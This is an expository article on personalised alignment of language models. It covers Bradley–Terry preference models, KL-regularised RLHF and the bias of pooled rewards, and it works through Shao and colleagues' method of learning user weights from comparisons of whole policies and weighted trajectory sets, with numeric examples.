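# Learning from Pairwise Preferences over Whole Policies in Personalised Alignment

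## Policies, preferences and the KL penalty

Personalised alignment adjusts an AI model, usually a large language model, to each user's preferences. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to human judgement. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a second model learns from their choices to predict which responses people will like, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high predicted scores. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices to produce one model for everybody, whereas personalised methods keep users' preferences separate, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

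Most of these methods ask users to compare options rather than rate them. People find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than how much they like either, and their comparisons are more stable over time. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) relies on comparisons for these reasons. A designer still has to decide whether users compare two single responses, two small sets of responses, or two complete ways of responding, and researchers disagree about this choice. Understanding the disagreement requires a few definitions, which one small example can illustrate.

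### An assistant with two users

Suppose an assistant answers travel questions, and its answers vary in brevity and warmth. When a user writes that an airline has cancelled her flight, the assistant can give either a short answer with only the rebooking number or a kind answer that commiserates and then goes through the options at length.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses or actions for each prompt or state. A language model is a policy, since it assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. If the assistant currently gives the short answer 20% of the time and the kind answer 80% of the time, those percentages are its policy for this prompt.

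A *trajectory* is one complete run of a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a sequence of states and actions and collects rewards (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The sum of those rewards is the trajectory's return. For a language model, a trajectory is one response, or one conversation if the rewards build up over several turns.

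The *value vector* of a policy, written V, is its expected total reward on each of k objectives. Here the objectives are brevity and warmth, so k = 2. If the short answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and the kind answer scores 1 and 3, the current policy has V = 0.2 × (3, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (1.4, 2.6). V is the same for every user. Each user also has a *preference vector* w, the hidden weights that the person puts on the k objectives, and the user's value for a policy is the inner product of w and V. In this example, Ana puts 0.75 on brevity and 0.25 on warmth, and Ben does the reverse.

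| | Brevity | Warmth | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Kind answer | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Current policy (20% short, 80% kind) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up and assumes that the learner knows the scores and lacks only the weights. For a real assistant, somebody has to supply those scores, or a method has to learn them.

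The inner product also restricts which preferences the model can represent. Ana assigns the same value, 2, to a policy that tosses a coin between the two answers and to one that always gives a middling answer scoring 2 and 2. If she dislikes not knowing which answer she will get, no choice of w can express that.

### From choices to rewards

Ana will not always pick the short answer, even though it suits her better. The usual description of such noisy choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their rewards. For two items with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

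$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

When the reward gap is 0, each item has a 50% chance of being preferred. The item with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 2. Ana's gap between the short and the kind answer is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so she picks the short one 73% of the time. Ben picks the kind one, also 73% of the time. The items can be single responses, or whole trajectories whose returns serve as the rewards. The learner applies the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that would have made the observed choices most probable.

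This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of both answers does not change any choice probability, so comparisons cannot determine a reward's zero point. The size of the weights does affect the probabilities. If both of Ana's weights double, she still likes the same things in the same proportion, but her gap becomes 2 and she picks the short answer 88% of the time. Shao and colleagues instead model a user who answers "indistinguishable" whenever two policies differ in value by no more than a small threshold. They too leave the length of w free, so that users can differ in how finely they discriminate.

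### The penalty and its solution

If the assistant is trained to maximise the rewards learned for Ana, it will give her the short answer every time. This does no harm when there are only two answers and the rewards are correct. But a real model can produce a vast number of responses, and their rewards are estimated from a limited set of comparisons. Some responses will therefore score well by mistake, and training will tend to make the model produce them.

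The common remedy is a *KL penalty*. The designer fixes a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and charges the trained policy π for departing from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

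The formula is for one prompt, and training averages it over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient β sets how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model near the responses on which the reward estimates are accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the penalty can fail at the first aim because it can be too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

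The penalised problem has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, we can move the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π\*.

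For Ana, with β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e^2.5 ≈ 2.44 for the short answer and 0.8 × e^1.5 ≈ 3.59 for the kind one. After renormalising, the short answer has a probability of 40%. This policy has a net value of 1.80, compared with 1.7 for leaving the assistant unchanged. Always giving the short answer, which she prefers, would net only 0.89, because a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 is subtracted from its value of 2.5. With a smaller β, the policy can move further. The short answer reaches 65% at β = 0.5 and exceeds 99.9% at β = 0.1. For Ben at β = 1, the kind answer goes from 80% to 92%.

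*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The formula can also be inverted to recover reward differences from the two policies. Ana's tuned policy has odds of 0.68 to 1 on the short answer, up from 0.25 to 1 under the reference. That is an increase by a factor of e, so with β = 1 her reward gap must be 1. Rafailov and colleagues use this inversion to train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

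Notation varies across the original papers. Some use a symbol for the inverse of β, so a large value of that symbol means a weak penalty.

### Why one reward does not fit two users

Suppose that 70% of the assistant's users resemble Ana and 30% resemble Ben, and that the developer pools their choices. The short answer wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59% of the comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to this figure puts the short answer ahead by 0.37, which matches neither group, since Ana's gap is 1 and Ben's is −1. Training with a light KL penalty (β = 0.1) then magnifies this small lead, raising the short answer from 20% of replies to 91%. Ben gets the reply he likes less about nine times in ten, whereas an assistant tuned to him alone would almost never give it.

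The pooled reward treats Ben's choices as noise around Ana's taste. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that fitting one reward to people who disagree implicitly applies a voting rule. With unlimited data and no constraints on the rewards, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no way of merging conflicting preferences is neutral between values, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF.

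Pooling can also misrepresent users' average preference. Suppose 60% of users are like Ana but with her weights doubled, and 40% are like Ben but with his weights quadrupled. The short answer wins 88% of comparisons in the first group and 2% in the second, or 54% overall, so the pooled reward favours it. The average of the users' own rewards favours the kind answer by 0.4, because the second group has stronger preferences. (This average assumes that a unit of reward means the same for Ana and Ben, which not everyone will accept.) *The Sign Estimator* (2025) identifies this bias as a general defect of reward learning from mixed populations.

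Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the loss a group suffers under a single reward. The bound rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. Their experiment closely resembles the case of Ana and Ben. Using film reviews, they constructed a majority that cared about positive sentiment but not length, and a minority that cared about concision but not sentiment. The model they trained on the pooled preferences wrote very positive text and ignored concision.

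Personalised training does not necessarily perform better in practice. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the empirical record as mixed, with some studies reporting gains over non-personalised baselines and others finding that those baselines often match or beat the personalised methods. One plausible reason is that learning a separate reward for every user leaves far fewer comparisons for each reward.

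### Counting the cost

*Query complexity* is the number of questions a user must answer before the learner reaches a stated accuracy. It matters because each answer carries little information. If Ana compares the same two replies nine times, the majority of her answers will favour the wrong reply in about 6.5% of cases, even if her answers are independent. Those nine questions cover only one pair, and there is no limit to the number of pairs an assistant may face.

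*Sample complexity* is the amount of data or practice that the learner needs. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count samples (interactions with the environment) separately from queries (requests to a human evaluator). Their method keeps every reward function that is consistent with the evaluator's answers so far, and queries the evaluator only when those functions disagree appreciably about a new trajectory. Separate counts are useful here because the number of queries depends on how hard the reward is to learn, regardless of how many samples the policy needs. In work on fixed datasets, such as that of Huang and colleagues, the samples are labelled pairs of responses, so one count covers both.

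The "stated accuracy" is usually a bound on *regret*, the value lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one for that user. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy for Ana always gives the short answer and is worth 2.5 to her. The current policy is worth 1.7, so its regret is 0.8. Studies of learning over many rounds add up the regret of each round.

Once a penalty is present, regret can be measured in more than one way. The policy that solves Ana's penalised problem at β = 1 is worth 1.90 to her. Its regret is 0.60 if only her reward counts, but zero under the penalised objective, which it maximises. Kang uses a third measure, which ignores the policy's randomness and depends only on whether the learner has ranked the right response first. Learning can look faster or slower depending on the measure, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*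 (2026) illustrates.

### Three things to compare

The *comparison unit* is the kind of thing that a learner asks the user to compare.

Shao and colleagues claim that a learner can find out whether someone prefers a policy that swings between good and bad results or one that is steadily mediocre by asking them to compare whole policies, but not by asking them to compare single trajectories. They also claim that the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

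They claim that, for small sets of outputs, a weighted set of at most k + 1 trajectories can match a policy's value vector exactly in a form people can read. For the travel assistant, this means three replies with a percentage beside each.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) claim in *LoRe* that a few comparisons between single responses are enough to fit a new user. The system first learns a shared set of reward functions from the choices of many earlier users, so it only has to find the new user's weights on those functions.

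## The case for asking a user to compare whole policies

Shao and colleagues make this case with an example of two policies. One produces a good run or a bad run at random, and the other always produces a mediocre run. A user who compares single runs will prefer the good run to the mediocre one, and the mediocre run to the bad one. Neither preference shows which policy the user would rather have.

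Suppose the good run is worth 10 to the user and the bad run 0, and each comes up half the time, so the erratic policy is worth 5 on average. If the mediocre run is worth 4, the user is better off with the erratic policy. If it is worth 6, the steady policy is better. The user's answers about single runs are the same in both cases, because 4 and 6 both lie between 0 and 10, whereas one question about the two policies gives the answer directly. (The argument needs answers that carry no information about the size of a gap, and noisy answers can carry some.)

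Shao and colleagues also consider asking users to compare single steps or to state their weights outright. But it is unclear what preferring one turn to another would mean without the rest of the route, and few people could confidently give weights such as 3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for road surface. Work on language models, such as *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), usually collects preferences about single responses.

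### The setting

The formal model is a *Markov decision process*. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Shao and colleagues treat intersections as states and turns as actions for a route planner. A run lasts H steps, and each step yields a reward between 0 and 1 on each of the k objectives, so every entry of a policy's value vector V lies between 0 and H.

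The learner has a complete model of this process, so it can compute V for any policy without asking the user. It can also compute the best policy for any set of weights using a standard planning method such as value iteration, which works backwards from the last step.

Preferences are linear, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, and no weight is negative. The learner only has to find the proportions between the weights.

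There is also a "do nothing" policy, worth zero on every objective. For the route planner, this means staying put. Shao and colleagues also give the examples of refusing to play a game of chess and having a chatbot give no answer. They acknowledge that choosing a suitable "do nothing" action takes knowledge of the domain.

Finally, the user never makes a mistake, but answers "indistinguishable" when two values differ by ε or less. The learner does not know ε.

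### Turning comparisons into weights

A comparison reveals which of two policies is better but not by how much, and the learner cannot work out the weights without some measure of size. The "do nothing" policy makes one possible. If a policy is worth 22 to the user, then following it with probability 0.5 and otherwise doing nothing is worth 11. The learner can shrink a policy's value by any factor in this way, and can look for the factor at which the shrunken policy is worth the same as some other policy. That factor is the ratio of the two values. (Decision theorists have long used a similar device, the standard gamble, in which a person compares a sure outcome with a lottery between a better one and a worse one.)

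Each ratio gives one linear equation for w. To have enough equations, the learner needs a *basis*, which is a set of policies whose value vectors are linearly independent (none is a sum of scaled copies of the others) and can be scaled and added to produce the value vector of every other policy. The basis contains d policies, where d is the rank of the value vectors. This rank is at most k, and it is smaller if, say, two objectives always rise and fall together.

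The procedure first finds a benchmark policy, against which the learner will measure all the others. For each of the k objectives, the learner computes the policy that maximises that objective alone. The user then compares these k policies in a knockout tournament, which takes k − 1 questions, and the winner becomes the benchmark.

The benchmark has to be worth enough to the user that other policies can be measured against it, which rules out a policy worth zero. Let v\* be the value of the user's best policy. The specialist for each objective scores at least as high on that objective as the best policy does. The k specialists together are therefore worth at least v\*, so at least one of them is worth v\*/k or more. The knockout chooses a benchmark worth at most ε less than the top specialist. If ε is no more than v\*/(2k), the benchmark is worth at least v\*/(2k), and no policy is worth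 more than 2k times as much as the benchmark.

The learner then finds the rest of the basis by computation alone. At each stage, it searches the directions perpendicular to the value vectors it has so far and adds the policy whose value vector extends furthest along one of them. It stops when no policy's value vector has a component in any perpendicular direction.

Next, the algorithm uses binary search between 0 and 2k to measure the ratio α of each remaining basis policy's value to the benchmark's. If the trial ratio is 1 or less, the user compares the other policy with a scaled-down benchmark. If it is above 1, the user compares the benchmark with a scaled-down version of the other policy. Each answer halves the remaining range until the user says "indistinguishable". The measured ratio is then within 4k²ε/v\* of the true one.

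With V₁ for the benchmark's value vector and α̂ for the measured ratios, the learner solves

$$\langle w, V_1\rangle = 1, \qquad \langle w,\; \hat\alpha_i V_1 - V_{i+1}\rangle = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d-1.$$

The first equation only fixes the scale. Finally the learner computes the best policy for the estimated weights and gives it to the user.

### A worked example

Suppose Carla wants a plan for her daily commute, with speed and scenery as the two objectives. The speed specialist is a fast plan with the value vector (10, 2), and the scenery specialist is a scenic plan with (3, 8). Carla's hidden weights are (2, 1), so the fast plan is worth 22 to her and the scenic plan 14. She cannot tell apart plans whose values differ by 0.3 or less.

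The learner asks Carla one question to choose the benchmark, and she prefers the fast plan. The true ratio is 14/22, or about 0.636. The learner searches the range from 0 to 2k = 4, starting in the middle.

| Trial ratio | Fast plan | Scenic plan | Carla's answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always: 22 | half the time: 7 | fast | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | always: 22 | always: 14 | fast | 0 to 1 |
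| 0.5 | half the time: 11 | always: 14 | scenic | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | three quarters of the time: 16.5 | always: 14 | fast | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | five eighths of the time: 13.75 | always: 14 | indistinguishable | search ends |

Carla has now answered six questions, one of them twice, since the trial at ratio 1 repeats the question that chose the benchmark. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix starts the search at 4 rather than 2, which would cost her one more.)

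With a measured ratio of 0.625, the second equation becomes

$$\langle w,\; 0.625 \times (10, 2) - (3, 8)\rangle = 3.25\,w_1 - 6.75\,w_2 = 0,$$

so the estimated ratio of the weights is 6.75/3.25, or about 2.08. The true ratio is 2.

If these two plans were the only ones, the search would have wasted Carla's time, because her first answer already showed which she preferred. The weights are useful for plans she has never compared. Suppose a compromise plan has the value vector (8, 7). Under the estimated weights, it scores 23.6 and the fast plan scores 22.8, so the learner recommends the compromise. The compromise is worth 23 to Carla and the fast plan 22, and she never had to consider the compromise herself.

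The estimate gives speed slightly too much weight, so the learner can recommend the worse of two plans when they are nearly tied. If the compromise plan scored (8, 6.1), it would be worth 22.1 to Carla, but the learner would still recommend the fast plan, which is worth 0.1 less to her. If no plan scores above 10 for speed or 8 for scenery, the most she can lose from this estimate is about 0.22.

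### Why the basis needs care

It may seem that the k specialists would make a good enough basis, and with Carla's two objectives they do. Shao and colleagues give an example with three objectives in which they fail. There is one state and there are four actions, with rewards

$$(8,\,4,\,2), \quad (1,\,2,\,3), \quad (7.08,\,4.17,\,2.92), \quad (1,\,3,\,2).$$

The first action is best on the first objective, the second action on the third objective, and the third action on the second objective. But the third action's reward vector is exactly 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the second (the decimals above are rounded). Once the user has compared the first two actions, the value of the third follows, so asking about it gives the learner no new information. The fourth action is not best on any objective, but its reward vector adds the direction that the other three lack.

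For example, suppose one user has weights (1, 12, 1) and another has weights (5, 1, 7). Both value the three specialists at 58, 28 and 60, so they give identical answers to every question about those actions and their mixtures with doing nothing, and a learner that relied on those questions could not tell the two users apart. Now add a fifth action with rewards (7.5, 4.1, 2.9). It is worth 59.6 to the first user, who should stay with the third specialist, and 61.9 to the second, who should switch.

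Value vectors that are nearly linearly dependent can also cause errors. Suppose the benchmark has value vector (1, 0), another policy has (1, 0.3), and the user gives both objectives a weight of 1. If ε is 0.3, the user calls the two policies indistinguishable. The learner then records a ratio of 1 and infers a weight of 0 for the second objective instead of 1. Choosing the policy that reaches furthest in each new direction makes the difference as easy to notice as the process allows.

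If every policy has only a small component in some direction, the estimate of w in that direction can be badly wrong whatever the learner does. Shao and colleagues observe that the estimated values of policies can still be accurate. Suppose the basis consists of (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), with η tiny. When the learner solves for the third weight, it divides any error in the last ratio by η, so the weight may come out far too large or too small. But the learner chose the last policy because no other has a larger component in the third direction. Using the weight to value a policy therefore multiplies the error by at most η, which offsets the earlier division. Their proof bounds the error in the values of policies without requiring the weights to be accurate.

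### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 states that the user answers O(k log(k/ε)) questions and that the regret of the resulting policy is at most

$$O\!\left((\sqrt{k}+1)^{\,d+14/3}\;\varepsilon^{1/3}\right).$$

The O notation gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors.

Comparing whole policies is attractive because the number of questions grows slowly. Suppose there are five objectives and the user can detect differences larger than 1% of the benchmark's value. Choosing the benchmark takes 4 questions and each of the four ratios takes at most 10, for a total of at most 44. With ten objectives, the maximum is 108. With five objectives, a user who could detect differences ten times smaller would answer at most 60 questions, because the extra precision adds only a few steps to each search.

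The number of questions does not depend on the number of available policies, even though a small decision process can have a huge number of them. Shao and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on finding the best item in a fixed list by comparisons, where the number of questions must grow with the length of the list even if preferences are linear. They avoid that limit because the user may also compare mixtures that are not on the list.

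The bound on regret is much weaker. The factor in front of ε^(1/3) grows exponentially with d because, in the proof, the error in each poorly measured direction feeds into the estimate for the next, and each step can multiply that error by as much as √k + 1. Shao and colleagues reply that k is usually small enough to treat as a constant.

Theorem 2 removes the exponential factor by ignoring directions in which no policy has much of a component. The learner fixes a cut-off δ, keeps only the basis policies that come before the first one whose new component is δ or less, and takes the shortest weight vector that satisfies the remaining equations. The regret is then at most O(k^(13/6) ε^(1/3)). The difference is large even for a handful of objectives:

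| Objectives (k = d) | Factor in Theorem 1 | Factor in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 360 | 4.5 |
| 5 | about 85,000 | 33 |
| 10 | about 1.2 billion | 147 |

(The appendix proof of Theorem 1 ends with an exponent of d + 16/3 rather than d + 14/3, which would make its column somewhat worse.)

The right cut-off depends on the user's ε, which the learner does not know. Shao and colleagues propose measuring ε by asking the user to compare the benchmark with shrunken versions of itself. Carla can tell the fast plan from a version shrunk by 1/64, a difference of 0.34, but not from one shrunk by 1/128, a difference of 0.17. Starting with a shrinkage of 1/2 and halving it each time, the learner needs seven questions to find this out.

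The cube root comes from choosing the cut-off δ to balance two errors. A small δ keeps directions that magnify measurement errors, which adds an error proportional to ε/δ². A large δ discards directions that matter, which adds an error proportional to δ. The two balance when δ is proportional to ε^(1/3), so halving the bound requires a user who is eight times as discerning.

Neither theorem gives a useful bound for Carla. For her problem, with H = 10, the expression reached in the proof of Theorem 2 is about 37 before any further constant, but her best plan is worth only 23. (The simplified form k^(13/6) ε^(1/3) treats the horizon, the length of w and v\* as constants, and also drops a factor of k^(2/3).) Her actual loss cannot exceed 0.22. The theorems are best read as descriptions of how the loss shrinks with ε, since the numbers they give for a particular user may be far too pessimistic.

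An example from Shao and colleagues suggests that the cube root may not be necessary. The basis in the example has value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, η, −η). When η and ε are both 0.01, two of the estimated weights can each be off by about 0.5. But the way the learner chose the basis restricts every other policy to a thin region, where a policy's estimated value is off by at most about 2.4ε. The error here is proportional to ε, which is far better than the cube root, but Shao and colleagues do not know whether this holds in general.

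There is another reason to doubt the cube root. If we take Shao and colleagues' model of the user literally, answers of this kind seem to reveal more about w than they allow. They hold that the answers cannot reveal w exactly, because they carry no information about differences below ε. But Carla says "indistinguishable" for every trial ratio between 13.7/22 and 14.3/22, and the midpoint of that interval is exactly the true ratio, 14/22. A learner that kept asking until it had located both ends could measure the ratio to any precision. In the model, then, the remaining error comes from stopping at the first "indistinguishable", though real people are unlikely to have a threshold sharp enough for this method to work.

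### Computing for many users

Planning takes most of the computation. For one user, the learner must solve the decision process on the order of k² times, each time for a given set of weights, mostly while it searches for the basis.

Most of that work can serve everyone. The search for the basis uses the user's answers only to choose the benchmark, and there are at most k candidates for the benchmark. The learner can therefore prepare one basis for each candidate, at a total cost of about k³ planning runs, and look up the right one when a new user has finished the knockout. After that, each user needs a single planning run for the final policy. Shao and colleagues give the total time for n users as

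$$O\!\left((k^3 + n)\,H|S|^2|A| + nk\log(k/\varepsilon)\right),$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With five objectives and 10,000 users, k³ + n is about 10,000, while repeating the whole procedure for everyone would give nk² = 250,000.

Each user still has to answer O(k log(k/ε)) questions, because the learner starts every conversation without any information about what people tend to want. LoRe (Bose et al.), by contrast, uses earlier users' choices to ask new users fewer questions.

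### When the assumptions fail

Shao and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments, so the case for their method depends heavily on how well their assumptions describe real users.

The assumption of error-free answers is the most fragile. Binary search never returns to the half of the range it has discarded, so a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose Carla mistakenly names the fast plan at the trial ratio of 0.5. The learner discards everything above 0.5, which is where the true ratio lies. It then tries 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5. Carla answers all of these correctly, preferring the scenic plan by more than 3 each time, so she never says "indistinguishable" and the procedure as published never stops. If a designer ends the search there, the learner takes a ratio of about 0.5 and estimates that she weighs speed against scenery at 3.5 to 1. It then recommends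 the fast plan, worth 22, over the compromise, worth 23.

If Carla chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the values above as rewards, she would have about a 12% chance of making at least one mistake in the five questions before the last. The search also converges on the questions she finds hardest. In the final trial, the two options differ by only 0.25, so she would pick the better one just 56% of the time. The model has no "indistinguishable" answer, so the learner would need another rule for when to stop.

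Shao and colleagues offer no defence against wrong answers. They state that their feedback is noiseless, unlike in dueling bandits, a line of research on learning from repeated and usually noisy comparisons. A designer could repeat each question and take the majority answer, but this would require many more questions near the end of each search. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* takes a Bayesian approach to personalising language models. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible preferences and updates it after each comparison, using a modified rule meant to limit the effect of noise. It chooses questions using a strategy based on generalised binary search, which selects the question that best divides the remaining possibilities. When the update allows for noise, a wrong answer lowers the probability of the true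 weights without ruling them out, so later answers can correct the error.

The assumption of a known process matters because the learner uses the value vectors to interpret every answer. Suppose the learner's model wrongly scores the scenic plan at (3, 6) instead of (3, 8). If Carla has tried both plans and judges from experience, her answers still give a ratio of 0.625. But the learner now estimates her weights at 1.46 to 1 instead of 2.08 to 1, because its error about the roads distorts its estimate of her taste. If she judges from the learner's description instead, her answers will fit that description and the weights may come out right, but the learner will later plan with the wrong figures.

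Shao and colleagues reply that the learner can first estimate the process from data and then apply their algorithm to the estimate. They expect the final loss to depend on the errors of both stages, but they give no bound on it and leave the analysis to future work.

"Do nothing" can also be a poor choice of zero point. Suppose Carla loses pay when she stays at home, so doing nothing is worth −10 to her. At the trial ratio of 0.75, the mixture of the fast plan and staying at home is worth 0.75 × 22 − 0.25 × 10 = 14, the same as the scenic plan. The search stops there, and the learner estimates her weights at 1.44 to 1. If the loss from staying at home fell under one of the k objectives and the learner knew its size, the learner could include it in the equations, although the limit of 2k on the ratios would need a new argument. The equations cannot account for a loss that lies outside the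 objectives.

A neutral zero is easier to find in some settings. Shao and colleagues point out that their method applies to any set of items with known features, even without a decision process, as long as the user's preferences are linear. Their example is choosing coffee beans by body, aroma and roast, where diluting the coffee with water takes the place of doing nothing.

A user must also be able to understand the policies she is comparing. Written out explicitly, a policy is a table of what the agent does in every state. Shao and colleagues point out that such a table for a self-driving car would hardly tell anyone how safe the car is. They therefore also let the user compare weighted sets of trajectories, which leaves the bound on regret and the number of questions unchanged.

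## The case for comparing small sets of outputs

Shao and colleagues show users a *weighted trajectory set* instead of a policy's full table. The set contains at most k + 1 runs of the policy, and the weighted average of their returns exactly equals the policy's value vector. In their model, a user's preference depends only on that vector, so she gives the same answer whether she compares two policies or their sets.

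One example is a trip to the airport by road or subway. The road takes 40 minutes nine times in ten, and 3 hours when there has been an accident. The subway always takes 1 hour. The road has only two possible outcomes and the subway has one, so a traveller can compare them quickly. The road takes 54 minutes on average, so it is better for someone who cares only about average travel time.

Each run in the set must be one that the policy could actually produce. Otherwise a set could have the right average but contain impossible journeys, such as a commute that jumps from Manhattan to New Orleans in a moment.

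### Why k + 1 runs are enough

A policy's value vector is the average of the returns of all its possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. In a plane, for instance, every point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners.

The proof of the theorem provides a way to find the k + 1 runs. Take any k + 2 runs with return vectors $\mu_i$ and weights $p_i$. There are always numbers $x_i$, not all zero, for which

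$$\sum_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i x_i\,\mu_i = 0.$$

Subtracting a multiple of each $x_i$ from the matching weight changes neither the total weight nor the average return. The algorithm increases the multiple until one weight reaches zero, drops that run, and repeats until k + 1 runs remain.

Suppose the road to the airport has two stretches. Each takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and each is jammed one time in five, independently of the other. The whole trip takes 40 minutes 64% of the time, 80 minutes 32% of the time and 120 minutes 4% of the time, for an average of 56 minutes. Travel time is the only objective, so k = 1 and two trips should be enough to match that average. The average stays the same if we take one percentage point from the shortest trip and one from the longest and give both to the middle one. Four such moves eliminate the 120-minute trip, leaving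 a 40-minute trip at 60% and an 80-minute trip at 40%, which still average 56 minutes.

### Building the set one step at a time

This method is too slow if it has to start from a list of every possible run, because a process with |S| states and H steps can have as many as |S|^H of them. Shao and colleagues avoid the full list by alternately lengthening the runs and compressing the set:

1. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes the expected value of continuing from each state with each number of steps left.
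2. It lists the possible first moves from the starting state. It scores each one by the reward so far plus the expected value of the rest of the run, and compresses the list to k + 1 partial runs.
3. It extends every partial run by each possible next state, multiplies the run's weight by the probability of that state, and compresses the list again.
4. After H steps the partial runs are complete, and there are still at most k + 1 of them.

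The first stretch of the road to the airport gives two partial runs. The clear one has a weight of 80% and an expected total of 48 minutes, and the jammed one has a weight of 20% and an expected total of 88 minutes. Their weighted average is already 56 minutes. The second stretch turns them into four complete trips, which the algorithm compresses to the two trips found above.

Theorem 3 gives the running time as

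$$O\!\left(k^4 H|S| + kH|S|^2\right).$$

The first term covers the H rounds of compression, and the second covers the backward calculation. With 3 objectives, 100 intersections and 20 steps, the expression comes to about 760,000, whereas there could be as many as 10^40 possible runs. Shao and colleagues also describe a second algorithm, which treats probability as a flow through a network of states and removes one path at a time. Its rough count is about 9.4 million.

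Language models are harder to handle because the state is the whole text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A designer could instead sample a few hundred responses, score them on each objective and compress the sample into a small set with the same average scores. These averages may differ from the policy's true averages.

### Rare events and risk

Shao and colleagues object to the simpler option of showing the user random runs without weights. They acknowledge that a modest random sample gives a good estimate of every average, but say it tends to miss rare events. A sample of 20 runs has only about a 2% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, and it takes 693 runs to have an even chance of seeing one. Suppose one car crashes once in 1,000 journeys and another once in 10,000. If a user sees 20 journeys by each, there is a 98% chance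 that she sees no crash and so has no reason to prefer the safer car.

A weighted set avoids this problem when crashes are one of the k objectives. To match the average exactly, the set for the first car must include a crash and give crashes a total weight of 0.1%.

The guarantee covers only what the objectives measure. The compressed set for the two-stretch road contains no 2-hour trip, although 4% of trips on that road take that long. Another valid set, which also averages 56 minutes, has a 40-minute trip at 80% and a 2-hour trip at 20%. A traveller whose check-in closes in 90 minutes would conclude from the first set that she will never miss her flight and from the second that she will miss it 20% of the time, when the true figure is 4%.

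Shao and colleagues' sets preserve the average of each policy, but they can make an erratic policy look steady. This would not matter to a user with linear preferences over travel time, but a risk-averse user's answer could depend on which runs the algorithm happened to keep. That is awkward because Shao and colleagues introduced policy comparisons with the example of a user choosing between an erratic policy and a steady one.

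The designer can fix this particular case by making missed flights a second objective. The set may then need three trips, and it must give late arrivals a total weight of exactly 4%. In the original airport example, with the same deadline, a traveller who takes the road saves 6 minutes on average but misses 10% of flights. The subway is then better for anyone who considers a missed flight worse than an extra hour of travel. But to add this objective, the designer has to anticipate the risk and model the trip in enough detail to track the time already spent.

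### What people can tell from a summary

Experiments on summaries of agents' behaviour suggest that people's judgements depend heavily on which runs they see. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) used three agents trained to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four people recruited online watched videos of two agents at a time, chose the better player, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

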